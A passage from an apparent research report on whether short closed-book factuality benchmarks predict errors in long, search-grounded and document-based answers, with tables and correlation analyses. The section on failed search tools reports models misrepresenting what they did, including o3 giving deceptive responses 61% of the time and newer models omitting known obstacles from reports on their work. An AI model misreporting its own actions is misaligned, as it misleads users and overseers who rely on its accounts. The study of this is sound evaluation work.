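Simple measures of the model's uncertainty also worked less well on long answers. One of them is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to its own words. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had an AUC of .90 on trivia and .76 on LongFact.

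These results suggest that the two formats share many internal signs of error, but that some signs appear only in long answers. However, Claude, using web search, labelled the long answers for both training and testing, and its labels matched a human's on 84% of a sample of 50 items. Probes trained on its labels may have learned some of its mistakes, which would help them on a test labelled the same way. The trivia questions and LongFact prompts also cover different subjects, so length may not explain the whole gap.

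### Training that changes short and long answers

Three groups of researchers trained small open models and measured errors on both short questions and long answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with several different rewards. A binary reward gave one point if nothing in the response contradicted the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise. Another reward was the share of claims that the documents supported, and a third was another model's rating of the response's overall quality.

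The table shows some of the results before and after training. The long answers are all biographies written in response to FActScore's prompts. Chen and colleagues took their short questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and the other two studies used SimpleQA. Question sets and graders differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model and training | Short questions answered wrongly | Unsupported claims in biographies |
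|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, binary reward | 71% → 27% | 76% → 46% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, share of supported claims | 82% → 73% | 82% → 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, overall quality | 71% → 69% | 76% → 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | MiMo-7B, short and long tasks | 51% → 14% | 81% → 73% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, short and long tasks | 71% → 13% | 71% → 24% |
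| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, FactGRPO | 15% → 53% | 65% → 66% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, KnowRL | 15% → 15% | 65% → 72% |

In the study by Chen and colleagues, short and long answers mostly improved together. They applied five training methods to each of two models and measured the results with two short-answer and two long-answer tests. Across the ten trained versions, the average change in short-answer errors had a correlation of .86 with the average change in unsupported claims in long answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten versions come from only five methods and two closely related models. Rewarding overall quality slightly improved short answers but made biographies worse.

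After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the PopQA questions, and its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). The model had apparently learned both to decline doubtful questions and to leave doubtful details out of its biographies. But Chen and colleagues trained it on real users' requests, so the result doesn't show that training on short questions alone would have this effect.

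Other researchers had less success with the same reward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried it on Qwen3-8B with different training questions. The average score on five long-answer benchmarks, which combines precision with the number of correct claims, rose only from 65.6 to 65.8. Their own method teaches a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps. It raised the average to 69.1, and the model also did better on PopQA, a short-answer benchmark, although all the training questions called for long answers.

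Results from Wang and colleagues' two models show that a short test can be a poor predictor of how much long answers improve. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 72% for MiMo-7B and 82% for Qwen3-4B, but the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell by 10% for MiMo-7B and 66% for Qwen3-4B. Neither model got more than 3% of SimpleQA right before or after training, so almost all of the improvement on SimpleQA came from abstaining. Abstaining can also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of a model's training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test, the model no longer identified any of the unanswerable questions.

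Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with less training than the original studies used. One method, FactGRPO, which rewards supported claims in long answers, more than tripled the model's errors on SimpleQA, mainly because the model declined to answer 41% of the questions, down from 81%. The share of unsupported claims in the biographies it wrote hardly changed.

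KnowRL trains a model on short questions and rewards abstaining more than a wrong answer. Evaluating the trained model on biographies comes close to testing whether abstention training carries over to long answers. But Llama already declined 81% of SimpleQA questions before training, and KnowRL raised that only to 82%, so there was almost no increase to carry over. After training, the biographies were slightly longer and less accurate.

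A third method, FAITH, also trains on short questions. After training, its model stopped declining SimpleQA questions and got 95% of them wrong. Its biographies had the highest precision in the comparison, but they shrank to a single short sentence with an average of 0.6 claims.

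## Experiments with search tools and supplied documents

In most of the experiments so far, models wrote from memory. Poor recall may matter less when a model can search the web or read documents the user supplies. But finding and using a source takes several steps, and the model can make a mistake at any of them.

### The steps of a grounded answer

Suppose a user asks how much notice a landlord in Scotland must give before raising the rent. A system with web search first has to decide whether to look the rule up. If it does, it writes a query, chooses among the results, reads the pages, writes the answer and cites its sources. It may also search again after reading. The table gives a possible error at each step and how far a closed-book test might help predict it.

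| Step | Possible error | Could a closed-book test help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Answers from memory with a rule that has since changed | Yes, if the test measures how well the model recognises what it doesn't know |
| Write a query | Leaves out "Scotland" and finds the English rule | Perhaps, because background knowledge helps |
| Choose pages | Relies on a letting agent's old blog post | Perhaps, for the same reason |
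| Read the pages | Misses an exception for some tenancies | Hardly |
| Write the answer | Adds a fine that none of the pages mentions | Partly, if the model fills gaps from memory |
| Cite the sources | Links to a real page that only covers deposits | Hardly |

If the user instead uploads a lease and asks about it, the model has nothing to search for. Its errors then come from how it reads the lease, writes the answer and cites the text, and closed-book tests are least relevant to these errors.

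Even a real improvement at one step may have little effect on the final answers. If a system has an independent 2% chance of error at each of the six steps, about 11.4% of its answers will involve an error at one or more steps. If better knowledge of its own limits halves the risk at the first step, that figure falls only to 10.5%.

### SimpleQA with search

SimpleQA is easy for language models that can search the web. A version of GPT-4o with search got 90% of the questions right, and GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HALLUHARD*, 2026). Without the web, GPT-5 with reasoning got 55% right and 40% wrong (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

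The way OpenAI built the benchmark explains much of this. Two annotators had already found each answer online, so the model only has to take one fact from a page, without combining sources or supporting a long argument.

These scores are of little use for comparing systems. If 3% of the questions are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated, that is about 130 questions, while a gap of one percentage point between two systems is only 43. The higher-scoring system may have matched more of the faulty reference answers by chance. Closed-book scores still vary widely, so it is more useful to ask whether they predict how well a model will do on harder work once it can search.

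### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed the HalluHard benchmark to be difficult even for systems with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify about travel plans that a mechanic mentioned the night before an alleged assault. Half of the research questions come from papers with over 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30.

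After the model answers, a second model generates the user's follow-up question from the conversation so far. Each conversation has three such turns, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

For law, research and medicine, the grader takes up to five claims from each response and looks for the sources cited. It can run several searches and read whole documents, including PDFs, whereas the older method SAFE uses only the snippets on a results page. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a response cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the test's questions must have answers that don't change.

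For programming, the grader looks at the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist.

The table shows the results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. The first three rows give the share of cited claims that failed, and the programming row gives the share of responses with at least one error.

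| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are far higher than most users would see, because the questions are deliberately obscure and a true claim counts as an error if the model cites the wrong source for it. By contrast, the GPT-5 models had error rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, even without browsing, because LongFact's topics are well documented online.

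Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases or for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, where the small increases could be due to chance.

Search reversed the order of the two models in all four subjects, although the gap in law with search was small enough to be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better on law, research and medicine, and Claude did better on programming. Two models are too few for a correlation, but the reversal is still striking because the opening questions and the grader were the same. A closed-book test with different questions would be an even weaker basis for predicting performance with search.

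### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Search was less effective at eliminating claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't contain.

With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed. This includes 6.4% of claims that had faulty references and 46.2% that cited a real source that didn't support them. Among claims with sound references, the failure rate was 49%, down from 66% without search. For Claude, the same rate fell from 74% to 24% with search.

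Fan and colleagues think the two models differ because of the sources they choose. GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from a link. Claude cited far more encyclopaedic pages. Its lower failure rate may therefore partly reflect citing sources that are easier to open, which might not be an advantage to a researcher who wants the original paper. The errors come from choosing and reading pages, which SimpleQA barely tests when models can search and doesn't test at all when they can't.

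Two postgraduates judged whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They matched each other 92.5% of the time, and the grader matched their agreed verdict 87.9% of the time. If the grader is wrong 12% of the time in each direction, Claude's true rate would be about 23% rather than the measured 29.6%, while GPT's would barely change from 52.6%. Such errors would make the two models look more alike than they are.

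In a conversation, unlike in a short test, the model's input includes its own earlier answers. On subjects that require citations, error rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. The repeated references are good evidence that some errors carry over, but they don't explain the whole rise, because the follow-up questions may also be harder. Also, when Zhao and colleagues planted errors at the start of GPT-4o's biographies, they found almost no effect on the rest. In programming, error rates fell as conversations moved from building something to fixing a particular function.

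### Does stored knowledge help a model to search?

The best argument for closed-book tests is still Jackson and colleagues' point that models search better when they have stored knowledge and can recognize its limits. Someone who knows a little about Scottish housing law will include "Scotland" in the query and notice when a page describes the English rule. A model that assigns high confidence to an outdated rule may never search.

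HalluHard provides some indirect evidence that stored knowledge is valuable. Fan and colleagues tested four GPT-5 models for which OpenAI also published SimpleQA results. None of these tests used search, though their settings may not match exactly.

| Model | Right on SimpleQA | Wrong on SimpleQA | Average HalluHard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 55% | 40% | 65% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 46% | 47% | 72% |
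| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11% | 31% | 85% |

SimpleQA accuracy predicts these models' ranking on HalluHard perfectly, but the SimpleQA error rate predicts it badly, with a rank correlation of −.6. The two small models made fewer errors on SimpleQA because they abstained on about half of the questions or more. HalluHard required full answers with citations, and there their lack of knowledge led to more errors. Four models from one family are limited evidence, and the pattern may not be due to stored knowledge, since larger models are better at nearly everything. It does show that a low error rate achieved by abstaining on short questions may not predict errors in longer work.

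Fan and colleagues also tested abstention with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items but guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training data, which contains nothing about an invented paper but may contain just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. If so, obscure papers would be the greater risk for a system with search, because a model with partial information about a paper might answer without looking it up. The models also abstained much more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's open-ended conversations, though the questions differed as well as the format.

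Researchers could test this directly by teaching one copy of a model more about a subject, leaving another copy unchanged, and giving both the same search tool. If the better-informed copy wrote better queries and chose better pages, its final answers should contain fewer errors even on facts that neither copy had learned.

### Facts that aren't in the documents

When the user supplies the documents, a model can miss a fact in them or invent one they don't contain. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured both errors in 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests processed 172 billion tokens (short chunks of text), mostly because each model read the same long sets of documents many times.

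A program fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents. For a set of leases, for example, the database lists who rents what and at what price, and which clauses each lease contains or leaves out. Because the database records exactly what is missing from the documents, the program can score answers without another model as grader.

Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and Roig calls a model's accuracy on these questions "grounding." Others require adding up or comparing facts across documents, for example to find the total rent one landlord receives in a given month. The remaining questions are traps that ask about people or companies that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

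The table shows six of the models, each at its best setting. A set of 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words.

| Model | Grounding (32,000 tokens) | Fabrication (32,000) | Fabrication (128,000) | Fabrication (200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.3% | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
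| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 35 models, and the median was about 25%. Model size predicted fabrication poorly, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invented fewer answers than the 70-billion one. Most models did worse with longer documents. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had fabrication rates of at least 10%, but some of the best performers, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at that length.

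Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting invention are distinct skills and only weakly correlated. However, in the published scores for 32,000 tokens, grounding and fabrication have a fairly strong correlation of −.69 across all 35 models. Among the 15 models with grounding above 90%, the correlation is only −.14, with a 95% interval from −.61 to .40.

Range restriction is enough to explain that drop. Grounding scores have a standard deviation of 18 points across all the models but only 2 points among the top 15, so the usual formula predicts a correlation of about −.11 in the narrower group. Across all the models, then, the two skills tend to go together. But a buyer choosing among the top 15 would learn almost nothing from their grounding scores about their fabrication rates, which range from 2% to 29%.

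A model's fabrication rate can't be converted into an error rate in use without knowing how often users ask about things that aren't in the documents. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air are about equally good at finding facts that are in the documents (90.2% and 91.5%), but when the answer is missing, Llama fabricates one 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. If 5% of users' questions concern something missing and the rest are simple lookups, Llama will get about 12% of all questions wrong and GLM about 8%. If 30% concern something missing, the figures become 22% and 7%.

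Even in the same kind of test, results with shorter documents can fail to predict results with longer ones. Across the 11 models tested at every length, the correlation between fabrication rates at 32,000 and 200,000 tokens is only .25. The correlation is this weak almost entirely because of GLM 4.6, which went from one of the lowest rates to the highest. Without it, the correlation is .76. A buyer who chose GLM 4.6 for its results with short documents could not have foreseen this change from the other ten models' results.

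Roig's study didn't include SimpleQA scores, so it doesn't directly measure how well a closed-book test predicts fabrication. Both tasks require a model to recognise that it doesn't have the answer, but with documents it can check by reading, whereas in a closed-book test it has to judge its own memory. Generated leases are also tidier than most real files. In an earlier paper on the method, Roig described success on such documents as necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

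### When the search tool fails

When a search tool returns an error, the model has to either tell the user that the search failed or answer from memory. This is much like a closed-book test, so if SimpleQA scores predict errors in any system with search, they should do so in this case.

OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done. The older model, o3, gave deceptive responses 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5 with reasoning, a relative fall of 82%. The share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly fell from 46% to 40%, a relative fall of only 13%, so a prediction based on SimpleQA would have badly underestimated the drop in deceptive responses.

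Training explains much of the difference. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and on impossible tasks, rewarding it for reporting that it couldn't do what the user asked. On one such problem, questions about an image that OpenAI had removed, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 87% to 9%. On AbstentionBench, a wider collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share it correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 had apparently learned to report a broken tool or a missing file much better than it had learned to recognise unanswerable questions in general.

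OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a task would normally require search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This ratio doesn't show how often users would encounter the problem, because it would be the same for rates of 50% and 5% as for 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions it includes in its own products to prevent such behaviour, so the rates in ChatGPT are probably lower. The test also doesn't count factual errors, because a model may not mention the missing tool and still answer correctly from memory.

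Later models don't always keep these improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that its two newer models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

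## Correlations between test scores across many models

The experiments above compared only a few models at a time or tested the effects of particular kinds of training. A validity coefficient requires scores for many models, and most such scores come from benchmarks. Researchers can therefore correlate a short factuality test with other tests much more easily than with errors in real use.

### What agreement between tests can show

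The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the usual checks on what a test measures in 1959. Tests of the same trait should rank people similarly, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more with one another than with tests of other traits, which is called discriminant validity. A correlation of .60 between a new anxiety questionnaire and an established one is evidence of convergent validity. But if the new questionnaire also correlates .60 with a vocabulary test, it may mostly measure how well people read.

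The same problem arises with language models because some are better than others at nearly everything. Suppose a short factuality test and a long-answer test each correlate .80 with an index of general ability. They would then correlate .80 × .80 = .64 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. If their actual correlation is .70, the partial correlation shows how much agreement remains among models of equal general ability *g*:

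$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}=\frac{.70-.64}{.36}=.17$$

A buyer choosing among models of widely varying quality could still use the .70 correlation, whatever its cause. But an arithmetic test might work just as well for that buyer, and the short factuality test would be little help in comparing models of similar general ability.

The names of benchmarks are a poor guide to which ones should agree. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that some question sets that seem to test the same skill rank models in opposite orders. "Hallucination" is an especially ambiguous label because it can mean a false statement or one that a source doesn't support. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels based on faithfulness to a reference text wrongly flagged 52.9% of factually correct answers. When the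 researchers removed extra details from the answers, the share fell to 23.2%.

Even a perfect correlation between two factuality benchmarks wouldn't show that either predicts errors in real use, because the second benchmark is only a proxy for those errors.

### AA-Omniscience and general ability

Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience with Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, which at the time combined ten other tests. They concluded that general ability doesn't consistently predict factual reliability. For example, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but guessed too often on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than its index score would suggest.

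They didn't publish a correlation, and a few exceptions don't rule out a strong correlation. If two normally distributed scores correlate .80, about one pair of models in five will be in the opposite order on the two tests. With 36 models, that would be about 130 of the 630 pairs.

Their results on model size are more informative. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of responses that weren't fully correct). Size therefore seems to affect accuracy more than it affects the tendency to guess. This is some evidence that the penalised score measures something a general ability index doesn't.

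Repeating the comparison with today's general index would be misleading. That index now includes AA-Omniscience, so part of any correlation would come from correlating the test with itself.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a larger set of scores from Artificial Analysis, captured in July 2026. It covers 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. AA-Omniscience was the only short factuality test among the twelve. Across the 96 configurations with scores on every benchmark, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was .79, and every pair correlated positively. A correlation of .79 between two factuality tests would therefore be only average for this leaderboard, where most benchmarks have little to do with factuality.

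Much of this agreement may come from model size or release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied factor analysis to a collection of reasoning tasks, looking for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between tests. The dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and both abilities and measurement error influence scores. This removed the dominant factor and predicted performance on new tasks better than an existing method. None of these tasks was a short factuality test, though.

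Developers of leading models rarely publish their sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend from every score reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%. (The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so its size is very uncertain.)

After this adjustment, AA-Omniscience had a loading of only .12 on the academic-knowledge factor, although Zhu had classed it as an academic benchmark. A loading measures how closely a test is associated with a factor. Its loading was .69 on a factor associated with multi-step work, such as completing tasks in a computer terminal. This is only weak evidence that a closed-book test measures something relevant to such work, because the loadings come from an exploratory analysis with three strongly correlated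 factors, and Zhu's rule for deciding how many factors to keep supported only one.

### Why Zhu's two tests disagree

Zhu mainly examined whether four benchmarks that imitate paid or multi-step work measure something distinct from general ability. The four did not form a factor of their own in a structural test, but a predictive test gave more support for the distinction. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven scores explained about 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained about 81%.

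The two tests require different amounts of evidence. In the structural test, a second factor counted as real only if its eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance it explains) was above 1.57, because random data could easily produce a value that large. The observed eigenvalue was .91. The predictive test only required the three factors to reduce prediction error reliably, by any amount.

A short factuality test's scores could likewise correlate too closely with general ability to form their own factor, but still slightly improve a prediction of errors. Zhu's data can't show whether AA-Omniscience does this because they contain no measure of errors in long or grounded answers. The predictive result also depends on the method. The three factors predicted better than the single average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

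### Closed-book scores against other kinds of factuality

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison, with scores for 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on four factuality tests. The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions on less common topics that interest users, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. The search test requires a search tool, the grounding test checks whether long responses are supported by supplied documents, and the image test asks about pictures. The paper gives accuracy scores but no correlations, so the correlations below were calculated for this report from those scores.

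| Pair of tests | Correlation across 15 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book and grounding | .33 | −.22 to .72 |
| Closed-book and search | .50 | −.02 to .80 |
| Closed-book and image | .53 | .03 to .82 |
| Grounding and search | .18 | −.37 to .63 |
| Grounding and image | .44 | −.09 to .78 |
| Search and image | .08 | −.45 to .57 |

The average correlation is .34, far below the .79 in Zhu's study, even though all four of these tests are supposed to measure factuality. This is poor evidence of convergent validity. The averages aren't strictly comparable because the models differ and Zhu used rank correlations, but the gap is large.

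When the correlation is low, a model that does better on one test can do worse on the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the closed-book test and 36% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. A buyer choosing between them to summarise contracts would pick the wrong model by going on closed-book accuracy.

Random error in the scores is too small to explain the weak correlation between closed-book and grounding accuracy. A narrow range of closed-book scores doesn't explain it either, since their standard deviation is 19 points. Abstention explains at most part of it. Claude models often decline to answer short questions, which lowers their accuracy, but leaving out all four raises the correlation only from .33 to .42.

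The correlation of .50 with search is also fragile. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on both tests, and without it the correlation is .27.

### Short questions and long answers

*HalluLens* (2025) reports scores for short and long answers from 13 older models, the strongest being GPT-4o. A language model wrote 5,000 short questions and 250 requests for longer answers from Wikipedia pages. The researchers measured the precision of the long answers by checking their claims against Wikipedia. They, too, published the scores without correlations.

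The correlations depend on the scoring method for the short questions. In the table, a positive correlation means models with higher scores on the short questions tended to have a larger share of unsupported claims in their long answers.

| Score on short questions | Correlation with unsupported claims, 13 models | Without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | .60 | .59 |
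| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | .52 | .66 |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | −.58 | −.25 |

Models that did better on short questions tended to do better on long answers, whichever score is used. The correlation of .60 has a 95% interval from .08 to .87. Without GPT-4o, accuracy on short questions predicts performance on long answers much less well, while the two measures of wrong answers predict it about as well or better.

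The four GPT-5 models tested on HalluHard showed the opposite pattern, with SimpleQA accuracy predicting their ranking better than the error rate did. HalluHard's questions were much more obscure, and neither study covers enough models to settle which score a buyer should use.

Both HalluLens tests draw on the same collection of Wikipedia pages, so a model that had learned those pages well would do better on both. Scores on a long-answer test based on other sources might correlate less with scores on the short questions.

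### Why models from one family count for less

The intervals for both sets of scores are calculated as if every model were an independent case, but the HalluLens models come from six families: Llama (four models), Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Claude (two each), and GPT-4o (one). Differences between families account for 89% of the variance in wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, and 86% of the variance in long-answer precision. Because the families are so small, the expected figure would be about 42% even if family made no difference.

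Averaging the models within each family leaves six cases. The correlation between wrong answers and unsupported claims rises to .71, but its 95% interval widens from .08 to .87 to between −.24 and .97. Treating each family as one case probably discards too much information, because models within a family differ. Still, the original interval is much too narrow.

Models in one family often share training data, and a developer that trains one model not to guess may train all its models that way. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, likewise cautions that 20 models sampled from seven families aren't independent cases.

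Pooling models from different developers can also make a correlation look weaker than it is within each developer. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test. The correlation was .72 across 34 models from ten developers, but above .87 within each developer that had at least four models. Some developers' models consistently scored higher in science than other developers' models with similar coding scores. A correlation across all developers therefore may not be a good guide for someone choosing between two versions of Claude.

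### How a correlation can change sign

The set of models matters even more in *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which examines scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard. These include scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The table shows how MATH and MuSR scores correlate in different groups of models, with model size in billions of parameters.

| Group of models | Number | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR |
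|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 4,576 | about .50 |
| Whole leaderboard, adjusted for size | 3,502 | .32 |
| Selected models | 188 | −.64 |
| Selected models, adjusted for size | 188 | −.63 |
| Selected models, 14–35 billion | 111 | −.68 |
| Selected models, over 35 billion | 50 | −.30 |

Among the selected models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, higher MATH scores usually went with lower MuSR scores, although a comparison across models of all sizes would suggest that the two scores rise together.

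Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but their results don't fully support this, because after adjusting for size the correlation is still positive across the whole leaderboard and negative among the 188 selected models. The selection seems to matter more. The selected models were those with detailed public scores, and well-known models are overrepresented among them. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or differences in training may contribute.

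Selecting models by overall quality can make two tests correlate negatively among the selected models, even when the tests correlate positively across all models. Suppose the two tests correlate .50, their scores follow a normal distribution, and a buyer considers only the top tenth of models by total score. A model that does poorly on one test can make this shortlist only by doing very well on the other, so the correlation among shortlisted models is about −.33. Selecting on one test alone would bring the correlation closer to zero but would not reverse it.

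Buyers risk creating this effect when they shortlist the top models from an overall leaderboard and then use a factuality test to choose among them. The factuality score may be misleading within the shortlist even if it is a good guide across the whole market. Published correlations rarely cover the particular models on a shortlist, so buyers would do better to test those models on the kind of work they will do.

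Some correlations remain high within narrower groups of models. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, correlated at .96 across the whole leaderboard and at least .88 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined. But these two tests are close to duplicates, and the closed-book and grounding tests in FACTS are much less similar. Among the five models with the best closed-book scores, grounding accuracy ranged from 36% to 74%.

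### When a test stops separating the best models

A test can also lose its predictive value as models approach the highest score they can realistically reach. Amin found that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Chance can easily determine the order of models whose scores are as close as those on SWE-bench.

OpenAI describes a similar problem with HealthBench, its test of how well models handle conversations about health. The GPT-6 Astra system card says that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for leading models, and that HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians, has been "much more predictive of improvements in other held-out evaluations". OpenAI doesn't publish a correlation or identify the held-out evaluations, and neither version is purely a test of factuality. But the remark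 concerns change between models, which few published studies of benchmarks examine.

OpenAI's scores for five models differ little on the older test. Both tests give credit for meeting rubric criteria, which favors long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length.

| Model | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
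| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 55.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |

The adjusted scores span 2.5 points on HealthBench and 12.9 on HealthBench Professional. If chance error had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on both tests, and each test had a true correlation of .60 with some other measure of performance, the attenuation formula would give observed correlations of about .29 for HealthBench and .59 for HealthBench Professional. A gap like this could arise even if the two tests' questions were equally relevant.

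When scores are this close, the scoring rule can also determine which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on HealthBench with the length adjustment but third without it. It ranks first on HealthBench Professional either way. Across these five models, scores on the two tests correlate at .82 with the adjustment and −.24 without it.

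## Developers' error counts on real conversations

Developers can sample their users' conversations and count the errors in them, which outside researchers usually can't do. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card also gives SimpleQA results for the same models, allowing a rare comparison between a short benchmark and a measure close to errors in real use.

### How OpenAI counted errors

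OpenAI chose prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had every model answer them with web browsing on, which is the default in ChatGPT. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for errors.

OpenAI reports a claim-level error rate, which counts any claim with a major or minor error, and a response-level rate, which counts only responses with at least one major error. A date that is wrong by one day might therefore raise only the claim-level rate.

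In the card, OpenAI calls GPT-5 with reasoning gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5 without reasoning gpt-5-main. It presents them as the successors to o3 and GPT-4o, respectively. The last three columns of the table come from a chart OpenAI published with the card. The SimpleQA results are for models without web access.

| Model | Right on SimpleQA | Wrong on SimpleQA | False claims in conversations | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
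|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

### What SimpleQA would have predicted

SimpleQA gives a poor estimate of how often a model makes false claims in conversations. GPT-4o's error rate on the test was 4 times its rate of false claims in conversations, while gpt-5-thinking's was 9 times its rate. A straight line fitted to the four models also gives poor estimates outside their narrow range of SimpleQA scores. The line reaches zero false claims at a SimpleQA error rate of 32%, so it predicts a false-claim rate of −4% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which got 26% of the questions wrong.

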